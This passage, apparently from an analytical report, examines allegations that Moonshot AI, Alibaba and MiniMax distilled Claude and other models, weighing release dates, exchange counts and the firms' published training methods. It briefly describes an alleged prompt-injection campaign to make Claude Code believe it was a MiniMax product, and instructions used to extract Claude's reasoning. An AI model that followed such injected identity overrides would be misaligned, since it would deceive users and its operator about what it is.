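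The dates fit the allegation better here than in DeepSeek's case. Apart from Fable 5, every model on the list was available by early October 2025, in time for K2 Thinking in November and K2.5 in January. But the list includes no models released between Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic says that most of the customer requests Moonshot AI forwarded in 2026 went to Opus models, yet the newest Opus model on the agencies' list is 4.1, from August 2025. The Fable 5 allegation is therefore probably based on different, more recent information than the rest of the list.

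### Whether K3 could have learned from Fable 5

Kratsios first made the Fable 5 allegation six days after K3's launch. Moonshot AI had very little time to use Fable 5, because Anthropic withdrew it soon after its release.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 10 June | Anthropic publishes Fable 5's system card, a document on its abilities and safeguards |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5; Anthropic switches both off for all customers |
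| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 16 July | Moonshot AI announces K3 and puts it on sale |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot AI of distilling Fable 5 for K3 |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI releases K3's weights and technical report |

Moonshot AI could have queried Fable 5 for apparently only a few days in June and for 15 days in July. It could have kept training on the June replies while Fable 5 was offline. It might also have changed K3 between launching it and releasing its weights, though nobody has shown that it did.

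Moonshot AI could easily have collected enough text in that time. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges over three months, which is an average of 250,000 a day, or 3.75 million in 15 days. If Moonshot AI had sent them all to Fable 5 and the replies had been as long as R1's training examples, it would have collected about 20 billion tokens, as many as in Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set. This is an upper limit, since much of the traffic went to Opus.

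Even 20 billion tokens of Fable 5 text would have made no real difference to K3's pretraining. Huang spoke of 20 trillion tokens when he explained the benefits of Moonshot AI's optimiser, and if K3's training set was about that size, the Fable 5 text would equal 0.1% of it. K3's design did not come from Fable 5 either. TMTPost's *China's Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking to Take on GPT-5* reported in late 2025 that Moonshot AI planned to use its new attention method in K3.

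Fine-tuning is a more realistic use, but it comes too early in the process. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's research notes on the technical report, lists the steps after pretraining. Moonshot AI first fine-tuned the model. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist versions, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. To get the full benefit of new fine-tuning data, the company would have had to repeat all of these steps.

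*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, reports that Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes for K3's reinforcement learning and evaluation. Sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in which the model could practise. The company says that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the engineers' work on optimising chip code. A working K3 must therefore have existed before the launch, very likely before 1 July.

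In two or three weeks, Moonshot AI could have fine-tuned the nearly finished model, or one of its specialists, on a narrow set of Fable 5 replies. The training itself can take only hours. It might have improved the model's style or its performance on a particular kind of task, but it risked damaging behavior learned through reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI could also have asked Fable 5 to grade K3's attempts, but Lambert thinks that Chinese companies could not afford to do this at scale and would not gain much from it. He concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. Replies collected in July would have been early enough to use in training K3.1 Pro.

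Anthropic's safeguards would have made the replies less useful. The system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) implies that Anthropic sends suspected distillation requests to a different model, so some of the "Fable 5" data may have come from a weaker Claude.

Moonshot AI had published results from its own tests of Fable 5 by mid-July, so it certainly had output from the model. It noted that Fable 5 had triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks in one long programming test. The company presumably reached the model through an intermediary or an overseas account. Such tests produce long records of a model at work, which are also good training material. As with DeepSeek, it would therefore be impossible to tell from the traffic alone whether the company was testing the model or copying it.

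Anthropic should have the best evidence, but its September report does not support the charge. Anthropic says that none of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, "with the exception of one illicit distillation case", which it does not explicitly identify. It mentions attempts to distil Fable 5 only in its account of Z.AI, which tried to copy the model's hacking skills and gave up. Its account of Moonshot AI's traffic does not mention Fable 5, so the one exception was almost certainly Z.AI's.

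The two accounts therefore conflict. Anthropic published its report two days after the advisory and counted Moonshot AI's traffic through July, so it could have confirmed the government's most prominent claim. The agencies may know of purchased transcripts or of access that Anthropic could not link to Moonshot AI. Their wording also allows a weaker claim, because saying that Moonshot AI extracted the data "to train" K3 describes a purpose and does not establish that the data improved the finished model.

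Earlier Claude models are much more plausible teachers. Anthropic says Moonshot AI collected Opus reasoning between May and July, and data from the first part of that period would have left more time for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Users on Hacker News also reported that K3 called itself Claude about 15% of the time. Lambert attributes this behavior in Chinese models to training on text in which Claude identifies itself. Such text could also have come from a purchased dataset, and it does not show which version of Claude produced it.

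### Moonshot AI's replies and its American users

Moonshot AI has said little about the charge. Its first public comments after K3's launch came on 21 July, a day before Kratsios's post, when Huang credited the model's progress to the company's optimiser, its attention method and its improved connections between layers. He said the optimiser got as much out of 20 trillion tokens as other methods got out of 40 trillion. All three are real techniques on which Moonshot AI has published research, but none of them concerns fine-tuning data.

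In its technical report, published five days after the accusation, Moonshot AI says it built the nine specialist teachers itself. This answers the charge only for the final step, in which K3 learned from those specialists. The step most open to outside help is the fine-tuning that came before the specialists. Neither the report nor China's Commerce Ministry, which rejected the accusation on the same day, described the data used in that fine-tuning.

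Kratsios also accused Moonshot AI of training on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, either newly acquired or located in Thailand. This accusation concerns export controls and is separate from the copying claim. If it is true, K3 relied more on American hardware than the company has admitted.

American companies have built on Kimi. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, acknowledged in March 2026 that its Composer 2 model started from K2.5 and that it had added a great deal of its own training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Dell's model hub lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable for K3. The White House has not asked such companies to stop. Axios reported in July that it was defending open-weight models in general while accusing Moonshot AI of copying. If K2.5 did learn from Claude, as the dates on the agencies' list would allow, Composer 2 probably inherited some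 of what K2.5 learned.

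## Alibaba

Alibaba's models are called Qwen, short for Tongyi Qianwen (通义千问), the chatbot it launched in April 2023. Their developers work at Tongyi Lab, which began inside Alibaba Cloud, the largest cloud provider in China. Alibaba can also profit from Qwen indirectly, whereas Moonshot AI earns most of its revenue by selling access to its models. A company that downloads a Qwen model for free may rent Alibaba's servers to run it, and Alibaba uses the models in its own online shops.

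In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. In September 2025 its chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said the company would invest more than that.

US export controls restrict Alibaba's access to Nvidia's best chips, so it also designs its own through a subsidiary, T-Head. In January 2026 T-Head published details of the Zhenwu 810E, a chip for both training and running models. It has 96 gigabytes of memory, as much as the original H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A new chip also needs its own kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the hardware, and Nvidia and its customers have spent many years writing kernels for Nvidia's chips.

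The Qwen team lost several of its leaders in early 2026. Lin Junyang, its technical lead and best-known representative abroad, announced in early March that he was stepping down. Yu Bowen, who ran the later stages of training, left at about the same time, and Hui Binyuan, who led the work on coding models, had already gone to Meta. Wu told staff that Alibaba would keep releasing open models and that Zhou Jingren would continue to run Tongyi Lab. Later that month, Wu moved the lab and the company's other main AI businesses into a new group, Alibaba Token Hub, which he led himself.

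### The Qwen models

Alibaba releases families of models, from ones small enough for a phone to ones that need a rack of servers, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each put most of their effort into one or two very large models.

| Released | Models | Parameters, total (active per token) | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | Seven sizes, 0.5 to 72 billion | Open |
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Not published | Closed |
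| April 2025 | Qwen3, smaller models | Six sizes, 0.6 to 32 billion; 30 billion (3 billion) | Open |
| April 2025 | Qwen3, largest model | 235 billion (22 billion) | Open |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion (35 billion) | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Closed |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, largest model | 397 billion (17 billion) | Open |
| February and March 2026 | Qwen3.5, smaller models | Five sizes, 0.8 to 27 billion; 35 billion (3 billion); 122 billion (10 billion) | Open |
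| April 2026 | Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Not published | Closed |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, smaller models | 27 billion; 35 billion (3 billion) | Open |

There are also separate Qwen models for images, speech and search. Qwen 3.7 followed these, and Anthropic names it in its accusation.

Alibaba has long reserved the name "Max" for closed flagships, which customers can use only through its app or API. But when Qwen3 came out in April 2025, its best model was open, and Alibaba didn't release a larger closed one until five months later. Qwen3.5 also began with a large open model. With Qwen3.6, Alibaba began to keep its large models for paying customers. It released the closed Plus model first, and the open models it released in April 2026, though good, had no more than 35 billion parameters.

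Qwen3.5's design resembles that of Moonshot AI's K3, and neither company could have got its design from Claude's replies. Three quarters of Qwen3.5's attention layers use the same kind of fixed-size table as K3, but Qwen3.5 fades all of the old contents at the same rate, while K3 can fade some rows faster than others. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Qwen3.5's simpler method in 2024. Alibaba used it in an open model in September 2025, a few weeks before Moonshot AI published its refinement.

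Alibaba also distils its own models, and its technical report on Qwen3 gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version. Training on replies written by larger Qwen models brought the small model to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics test. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 67.6%, using 17,920 chip-hours. As an alternative to reinforcement learning, Alibaba had the small model write its own replies and adjusted its probabilities towards a larger model's at every token. This method reached 74.4% in about 1,800 chip-hours. A customer of Claude could train a model on Claude's replies but could not use this last method, because it requires the larger model's probabilities.

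### Why other developers build on Qwen

A developer who wants a model for one job, such as sorting insurance claims, usually fine-tunes an open model because that is far cheaper than training one from scratch. The model's size has to suit the hardware. At four bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model needs about 2 gigabytes of memory for its weights and can run on a phone. A 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card, while the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 needs about 200 gigabytes. With Qwen, a team can test an idea on a small model and then repeat the test on a larger one of the same design.

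Alibaba releases most of its open models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. For many of the smaller sizes, it also releases the base model, which researchers need to study fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used Qwen models for most of its small versions of R1. Singapore's national AI programme built a version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on Qwen3.

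Models built on Qwen also inherit what it learned from its training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test. The model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model of similar size. Qwen had evidently seen much of the test during training, so some published gains in "reasoning" on Qwen models may have been partly recall. If recent Qwen models learned from Claude, thousands of models whose developers never sent Claude a request would carry some of what Qwen learned from it.

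### What the advisory alleges

In their only detailed sentence about Alibaba, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that in late 2025 the company distilled "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5" to improve software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation, and the way it combined reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and distillation. Elsewhere they say that industrial-scale distillation improved the Qwen family.

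The list of teacher models is imprecise. Its first three entries overlap, because the Claude 4 generation includes versions of both Opus and Sonnet. The agencies also do not name a Qwen version as the student. The dates are consistent with the accusation, since GPT-5 and several Claude 4 models were on sale by the autumn of 2025 and could have been used for Qwen3.5 the following February.

Alibaba runs some of the world's largest shopping sites, so customer-service dialogue is a believable target. Image creation is harder to understand, because Claude and GPT-5 write text. The agencies may mean descriptions for training an image model, drawings written as code, or personalities for chatbots that play a character.

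Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba of anything in its February disclosure, although the agencies say the copying took place before then. Anthropic's later claims about Alibaba concern traffic from the spring and summer of 2026, so they neither confirm nor contradict the agencies' account of what happened in 2025.

### Anthropic's two counts

Anthropic made its first claim in a letter of 10 June 2026 to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), a Reuters story by a reporter who had seen the letter, made the claim public two weeks later. Anthropic made the second claim in a threat report published on 10 September.

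| | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 22 April to 5 June | May to July |
| Length | 45 days | 92 days |
| Exchanges | Over 28.8 million | Over 151 million |
| Average per day | 640,000 | 1.64 million |
| Fraudulent accounts | Almost 25,000 in all | More than 3,500 at the peak |

The periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, which is 36 of the 45 days in the first count. Adding the totals would therefore count most of the June figure twice and give about 180 million. If traffic was even across the first period, about 23 million exchanges fell in the overlap and 5.8 million before it, so the combined total would be about 157 million.

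At its peak, the traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a little under twice the average for the three months. That is about 860 a day for each of the 3,500 accounts, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Thousands of accounts working at that rate at once look more like an automated system, which is what Anthropic describes, although a single programmer running several coding agents could produce as much on a busy day.

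If 23 million exchanges fell in the period both counts cover, the other 128 million came in the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. That is 2.3 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. Alibaba may have sped up after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic may have later traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba. Anthropic has not published daily figures that would show which happened.

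### How the alleged collection worked

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then saved these transcripts and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning. This method was simpler than the one Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which recovered hidden reasoning that Claude had already produced. Alibaba would have received reasoning that Claude wrote for the visible reply, which may differ from its hidden reasoning, but a model trained on it can still learn a method for solving problems.

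The requests went to Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and concentrated on software engineering, long agent tasks, and kernels. Kernels would naturally interest a company with its own chips, though Anthropic does not make that connection. Anthropic also accuses Alibaba of using Claude as a research assistant to work on infrastructure for model development, practice environments for reinforcement learning, and new model designs. That work would not put Claude's text in a training set, and a count of exchanges would not distinguish it from distillation.

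The first pool, nearly 5,000 of the accounts, used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who was behind it. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Anthropic says that the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The dates cast doubt on this for the first two. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and the largest Qwen3.5 model on 16 February, which left 11 days to collect replies, train on them and prepare a release. Qwen3.6 appeared during April. Anthropic's two counts start on 22 April and 1 May, so the exchanges in them could hardly have trained the first releases of either generation, though they could plausibly have helped to train the first release of Qwen 3.7. Alibaba might have used earlier traffic that Anthropic has not counted, or trained updated versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 later.

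### No answer from Alibaba

Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about the June letter. The next day, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that the company had not responded to the state-run Global Times either. In July, the business news site People Matters wrote that Alibaba had still not publicly addressed the allegations. The company gave no immediate comment on the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). After Anthropic's September report, Now Finance's *【AI大戰】Anthropic:阿里「蒸餾」攻擊最猛烈 月之暗面借Claude「過橋」* (2026) included replies from the Foreign and Commerce Ministries but none from Alibaba.

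Alibaba has been less quiet about being listed as a Chinese military company. On 23 June, the day before the letter became public, it sued the US Defense Department over the listing. Leiphone's *阿里一周两次硬刚美国* (2026), a Chinese technology column, presents the lawsuit as half of a two-part counter-attack on Washington and Anthropic. But the column quotes no statement by Alibaba about Claude, and the arguments against Anthropic are the columnist's own.

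That case includes a counter-charge that Anthropic distilled Alibaba's model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in late May, some users who asked it in Chinese what model it was were told it was Qwen, and Leiphone took this as a sign of distillation. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, thinks a mixture of stray Qwen text in the training data and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt is more likely, perhaps with some resellers passing requests to a different model. That explanation is reasonable and applies equally to Chinese models that call themselves Claude, so a model misidentifying itself is poor evidence against either side.

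In July, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In late June, developers had found that the tool checked users' time zones and connection settings and hid small markers in the requests it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee called this "an experiment we launched in March" against unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Alibaba cited "back-door risks" in an internal notice and set the ban to start on 10 July, according to Shen's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Staff were to switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding tool. Tom's Hardware, citing Chinese reports, said they also had to uninstall every other Anthropic product.

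A company has good reason to object to hidden markers in a tool that reads its source code. The ban also suggests that employees had been using Claude Code at work, although Anthropic does not sell it in China. That does not amount to an admission of distillation, since programmers all over China used the tool. Anthropic introduced the markers a month before the first period it counted, so they may have helped it identify who was behind the accounts, but it has not said whether they did.

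The ban probably did not end the traffic. If the June letter counted every exchange up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million came later. At no more than 3 million a day, these would have continued until at least 16 July, several days after the ban took effect. The alternative is that the letter missed a large part of the spring traffic. A rule about office software would not necessarily have stopped an automated system for collecting replies, which need not use Claude Code.

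### Why the richest company would copy the most

Fortune (2026) presents copying as a cheaper way to close the gap with the American companies, and adds that the charge, if true, could serve as proof of Claude's value. But saving money is a weak motive for Alibaba, which has more money for training than the other five companies.

Alibaba's wealth matters more because it makes copying on this scale affordable. If each of the 151 million replies had been as long as an average training example for DeepSeek's R1, the total would have been about 800 billion tokens. At Opus's list price of $25 per million output tokens, that would have cost about $20 million, or roughly 0.1% of a year's spending under Alibaba's 2025 plan. Long prompts could have multiplied the bill, though resellers' discounts could have reduced it. Even ten times that amount would have been a small expense for Alibaba, though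 a very large one for most start-ups.

Alibaba also has more uses for the replies. It trains models of many sizes, and small models gain a great deal from learning from a stronger model, as its own Qwen3 experiment shows. It employs far more engineers than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, and some of the alleged traffic was ordinary research and programming. It cannot freely buy the American chips it wants, and an answer from Claude saves some of the computing Qwen would need to find one by trial and error.

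Some Chinese commentators look for the explanation in the accusers' motives. *千问遇美狙击，阿里AI总困于“盘外招”*, published by 钛媒体, the Chinese edition of TMTPost, compares Alibaba to the lead sheep that always has to face the wolves. Tian Feng, a former head of research at an institute of SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused too, told Chen and Zhang that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic has more to gain from hurting a strong competitor than a weak one, but this would not explain why it attributes so much more traffic to Alibaba than to Moonshot AI, whose K3 was the greater threat that summer.

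The ranking also depends on how Anthropic counts. Alibaba's daily average is only about twice DeepSeek's, although its published total is more than twelve times as large. Traffic may also be harder to attribute to Alibaba, because it rents servers to much of the Chinese AI industry and requests from its network may come from customers. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic has not explained how it separated these from Alibaba's own.

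## MiniMax

MiniMax began as a consumer business. Yan Junjie, a former vice-president of SenseTime, founded it with colleagues in 2021 and is its chairman and chief executive. Its best-known apps are Talkie, in which users chat with invented characters, and Hailuo AI, which makes short videos from written descriptions. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in September 2025, alleging that Hailuo copied their film characters.

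MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. By early March its shares had risen more than 230%, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). The figures below come from the company's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) and *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Loss | Adjusted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
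| 2023 | $3.5 million | $269 million | $89 million |
| 2024 | $30.5 million | $465 million | $244 million |
| 2025 | $79.0 million | $1,872 million | $251 million |
| First half of 2026 | $116.6 million | $358 million | $293 million |

MiniMax's large 2025 loss is mostly an accounting effect. According to Digital Today, accounting rules treated investors' convertible preferred shares as a debt that grew as the company became more valuable. Those shares became ordinary shares when MiniMax listed. The adjusted loss, which excludes this effect, was larger in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, mainly because MiniMax spent more on cloud computing for training.

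MiniMax now earns more from selling access to its models than from its apps. The apps brought in 70% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 37% a year later. The company had 568 employees and $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June 2026. About 61% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, so American sanctions could hurt it badly.

### The M-series

| Model | Released | Attention | What was new |
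|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-Text-01 | January 2025 | Mostly "lightning" | Very long texts |
| M1 | June 2025 | Mostly "lightning" | Long reasoning before the answer |
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | Full | Much smaller; built for coding and agentic tasks |
| M2.1 | 23 December 2025 | Full | More programming languages |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | Full | Stronger coding, office work |
| M2.7 | March 2026 | Full | Could debug failed training runs and edit its own agent software |
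| M3 | 1 June 2026 | Sparse | A million tokens at once, images and video, control of a desktop computer |

Text-01 and M1 have 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. The M2 models have 230 billion and use 9.8 billion per token, about a fifth as many as M1. Using fewer parameters per token matters for agents, which may call the model hundreds of times in one task. Kellogg (2025) noted that M2's weights were released in an 8-bit format, which makes the download roughly 230 gigabytes.

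MiniMax released M1 under the Apache 2.0 licence and M2 under the MIT License. It priced M2 at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and advertised this as 8% of the price of Claude Sonnet.

M3 was MiniMax's leading text model when the agencies published their advisory. The company reported that it scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 56.2% for M2.7.

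MiniMax released its next text model, M3.1 Flash, on 19 October. EconoTimes' *MiniMax Releases M3.1 Flash After Space Bunny Leads OpenCode Usage* (2026) gives the model's price as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. The following day MiniMax's shares fell as low as HK$168.30, their lowest since the listing, according to Caixin's *MiniMax沉寂4个多月后再发新文本模型 大幅降价抢性价比市场* (2026). In December the company introduced MiniMax M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters.

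### Lightning attention, and why M2 dropped it

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. M1 avoided most of this work by using lightning attention in seven of every eight layers. *MiniMax-01* (2025) records that members of MiniMax's team invented the method.

Ordinary attention turns its comparison scores into percentages before using them. Lightning attention leaves this step out, and the output for token $t$ becomes a plain sum that can be regrouped:

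$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} (q_t k_s^{\top})\, v_s = q_t \sum_{s \le t} k_s^{\top} v_s$$

Here $q_t$ describes the information relevant to the current token, $k_s$ is a label for an earlier token $s$, and $v_s$ is that token's information. The sum on the right does not contain $q_t$, so the model can store it as a fixed-size table and add to it at every token. Moonshot AI's K3 uses a more elaborate table of the same kind.

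Updating a table one token at a time is slow on chips designed to do thousands of multiplications at once. Lightning attention therefore cuts the text into blocks of $B$ tokens. It compares the tokens within a block directly, as on the left of the equation, and uses the table for everything before the block. For $n$ tokens and vectors of $d$ numbers, this takes about $nd^2 + nBd$ multiplications, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. With $d = 128$ and $B = 256$, a million tokens take roughly 49 billion multiplications per head, against 64 trillion for ordinary comparisons. MiniMax calculated in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) that M1 needed a quarter as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens.

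Four months later, M2 went back to full attention in every layer. MiniMax (2025) published an explanation within days because so many developers asked why. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives more detail. The mixed design had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but in larger models it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several facts from different places. The software for running models with the mixed design was also less mature. For instance, it could not easily reuse stored work when two requests began with the same text.

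For M2, MiniMax tried another way to reduce computation, sliding-window attention, in which some layers use only the most recent part of the text. It continued pretraining several versions on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
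| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English from a rare language | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Someone who ran only the tests in the top three rows would have chosen the windowed design, which takes less compute. After fine-tuning, the windowed version also fixed fewer software bugs (50.2% against 54.7%), though it did better on some shorter agentic tasks.

Many readers took M2 as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), written by a developer of mixed designs, objected that MiniMax had not said so. The objection soon gained support from M3, which keeps a record of every earlier token but uses a quick filter to select the relevant blocks and reads only those. MiniMax says that M3 needs a twentieth of its predecessor's computing per token at a context length of a million tokens, and that the design matched full attention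 on the vast majority of abilities.

MiniMax could not have obtained these results by training on Claude's replies. It had to build the alternatives and pay for long test runs, although a coding assistant may have helped its engineers write the software.

### M2's unnamed teachers

M2's skills as an agent came mostly from later training, in which MiniMax itself reports using distillation. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, published in May 2026, says that training examples of web research, office work, financial analysis and slide-making were "distilled from a rotating set of strong teacher models". For slides, MiniMax preferred the teachers whose work looked best.

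It does not name the teacher models. They could have been earlier MiniMax models, open-weight models from other Chinese companies, or Claude and Gemini. But Anthropic had publicly accused MiniMax three months earlier, so if MiniMax had used only permitted models, it would have had good reason to list them.

MiniMax does not mention teacher models when describing its coding data. It says it collected proposed code changes from the software-sharing site GitHub and had software agents rebuild the environment in which each program runs. The model earned a reward for fixing a bug only if its fix passed tests that the faulty program had failed and did not break anything that already worked. These rewards do not require a teacher's answer, but the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning requires example solutions, and MiniMax does not say which models wrote them.

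The reinforcement learning method, CISPO, is MiniMax's own and dates from M1. In DeepSeek's method, a token in a successful attempt stops influencing the update once its probability has risen too far. MiniMax found that this silenced rare but useful words such as "however" and "wait", whose probabilities change quickly. CISPO keeps every token and limits its weight:

$$\text{update} \propto \min(\rho_t,\ 1+\varepsilon)\, A\, \nabla \log q(y_t)$$

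where $A$ is the attempt's advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. If "wait" rises from 1% to 3%, $\rho_t$ is 3. With a limit of 1.2, DeepSeek's formula would ignore the word, while CISPO counts it with a weight of 1.2.

MiniMax also rewarded M2 for finishing tasks quickly, which encouraged it to run several tools at once. In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka considers several of the design decisions fairly conventional on their own but finds the combination more revealing.

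### Three different charges

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that in late 2025 MiniMax distilled reasoning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and software-engineering abilities to improve M2. They list three Google sources (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and "Gemini 1") and three Anthropic sources (Sonnet 4, an unspecified "Claude Opus" and the programming tool Claude Code). MiniMax is the only one of the six companies for which they list no GPT model.

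This is the charge that concerns copying. MiniMax could have fine-tuned M2 on Claude's reasoning and code. Claude's replies would not have revealed a reinforcement learning method, though, and MiniMax already had one, CISPO. The agencies may mean that Claude or Gemini wrote practice tasks for M2 or graded its attempts.

They also say that MiniMax's staff used Claude Code to write, analyse and improve the company's own software. That would break Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers, and probably its ban on using Claude to build competing products. But it would not be distillation, because it would not put any of Claude's text into M2's training set.

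The difference can disappear if the company saves the sessions. A log of Claude finding a bug, editing the code and running the tests is an excellent training example. The agencies list Claude Code among M2's sources, which suggests they think MiniMax used such logs. They do not say how much of the programming became training data.

The agencies also accuse MiniMax of using "prompt injections" to try to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. A prompt injection is text placed in a model's input to override its operator's instructions. The agencies don't quote any of these prompts or say whether they worked.

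Training is one plausible purpose. If Claude answered as MiniMax, training on those answers would help keep M2 from calling itself Claude, as users said K3 sometimes did. MiniMax might also have wanted to pass Claude's answers to customers under its own name, as Anthropic says Moonshot AI did, though nobody has accused MiniMax of that. Another possible explanation is innocent. Developers can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, and MiniMax supports this for M2. An engineer adapting the tool would naturally replace the instructions that call the model Claude. But those requests should normally go to MiniMax's servers, so this explains the charge only if some went to Anthropic by mistake or for comparison.

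### Gemini 3 Pro came too late for M2

| Date | MiniMax | Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 |
| June 2025 | M1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, final version |
| 5 August 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 27 October 2025 | M2 | |
| 18 November 2025 | | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 November 2025 | | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 23 December 2025 | M2.1 | |
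| 5 February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 12 February 2026 | M2.5 | |

Google released Gemini 3 Pro 22 days after MiniMax released M2, so the original M2 cannot have been trained on Gemini 3 Pro's outputs. M2.1 could have been, since it came out five weeks after Gemini 3 Pro, and M2.5 could have been more easily because it came later. The allegation can therefore be true only if "M2" means the whole family, as "V3" must in DeepSeek's case.

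"Gemini 1", by contrast, is too old. Google had withdrawn the original Gemini 1.0 models from its API by the spring of 2025, so MiniMax could not have queried them late that year. The entry may be a misprint or refer to replies saved earlier. Sonnet 4, the earlier Opus 4 models and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all available in time for M2.

### Thirteen million exchanges

Anthropic made its own accusation earlier, in February 2026, when it attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, about four fifths of the total for the three companies it named. The requests concerned agentic coding and the use and coordination of tools, the abilities MiniMax promoted in M2.

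Anthropic discovered the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. Anthropic did not name either model. The MiniMax model must have been out by 23 February, when Anthropic's post appeared, so the most likely pairs are Sonnet 4.5 with M2, Opus 4.5 with M2.1 or M2.5, and Opus 4.6 with M2.5. If the Claude model was Opus 4.6, MiniMax would have had only a week to use its replies.

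A company drawing on a "rotating set" of teacher models might well keep using an older one alongside the new one, which could explain why half the traffic did not move to the new model. A reseller's traffic could look the same, because some customers upgrade at once and others don't.

The 13 million exchanges were enough to matter for training. If each reply had been as long as an average training example for DeepSeek's R1, the replies would have totaled about 70 billion tokens, three and a half times Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. Single steps in a coding task are usually much shorter, but even at 500 tokens each they would total 6.5 billion tokens. At 50 steps per task, the exchanges would cover 260,000 tasks. At Claude Sonnet's list price for output, 70 billion tokens would have cost about $1 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on research and development in the first half of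 2025. Long prompts would have added to the cost.

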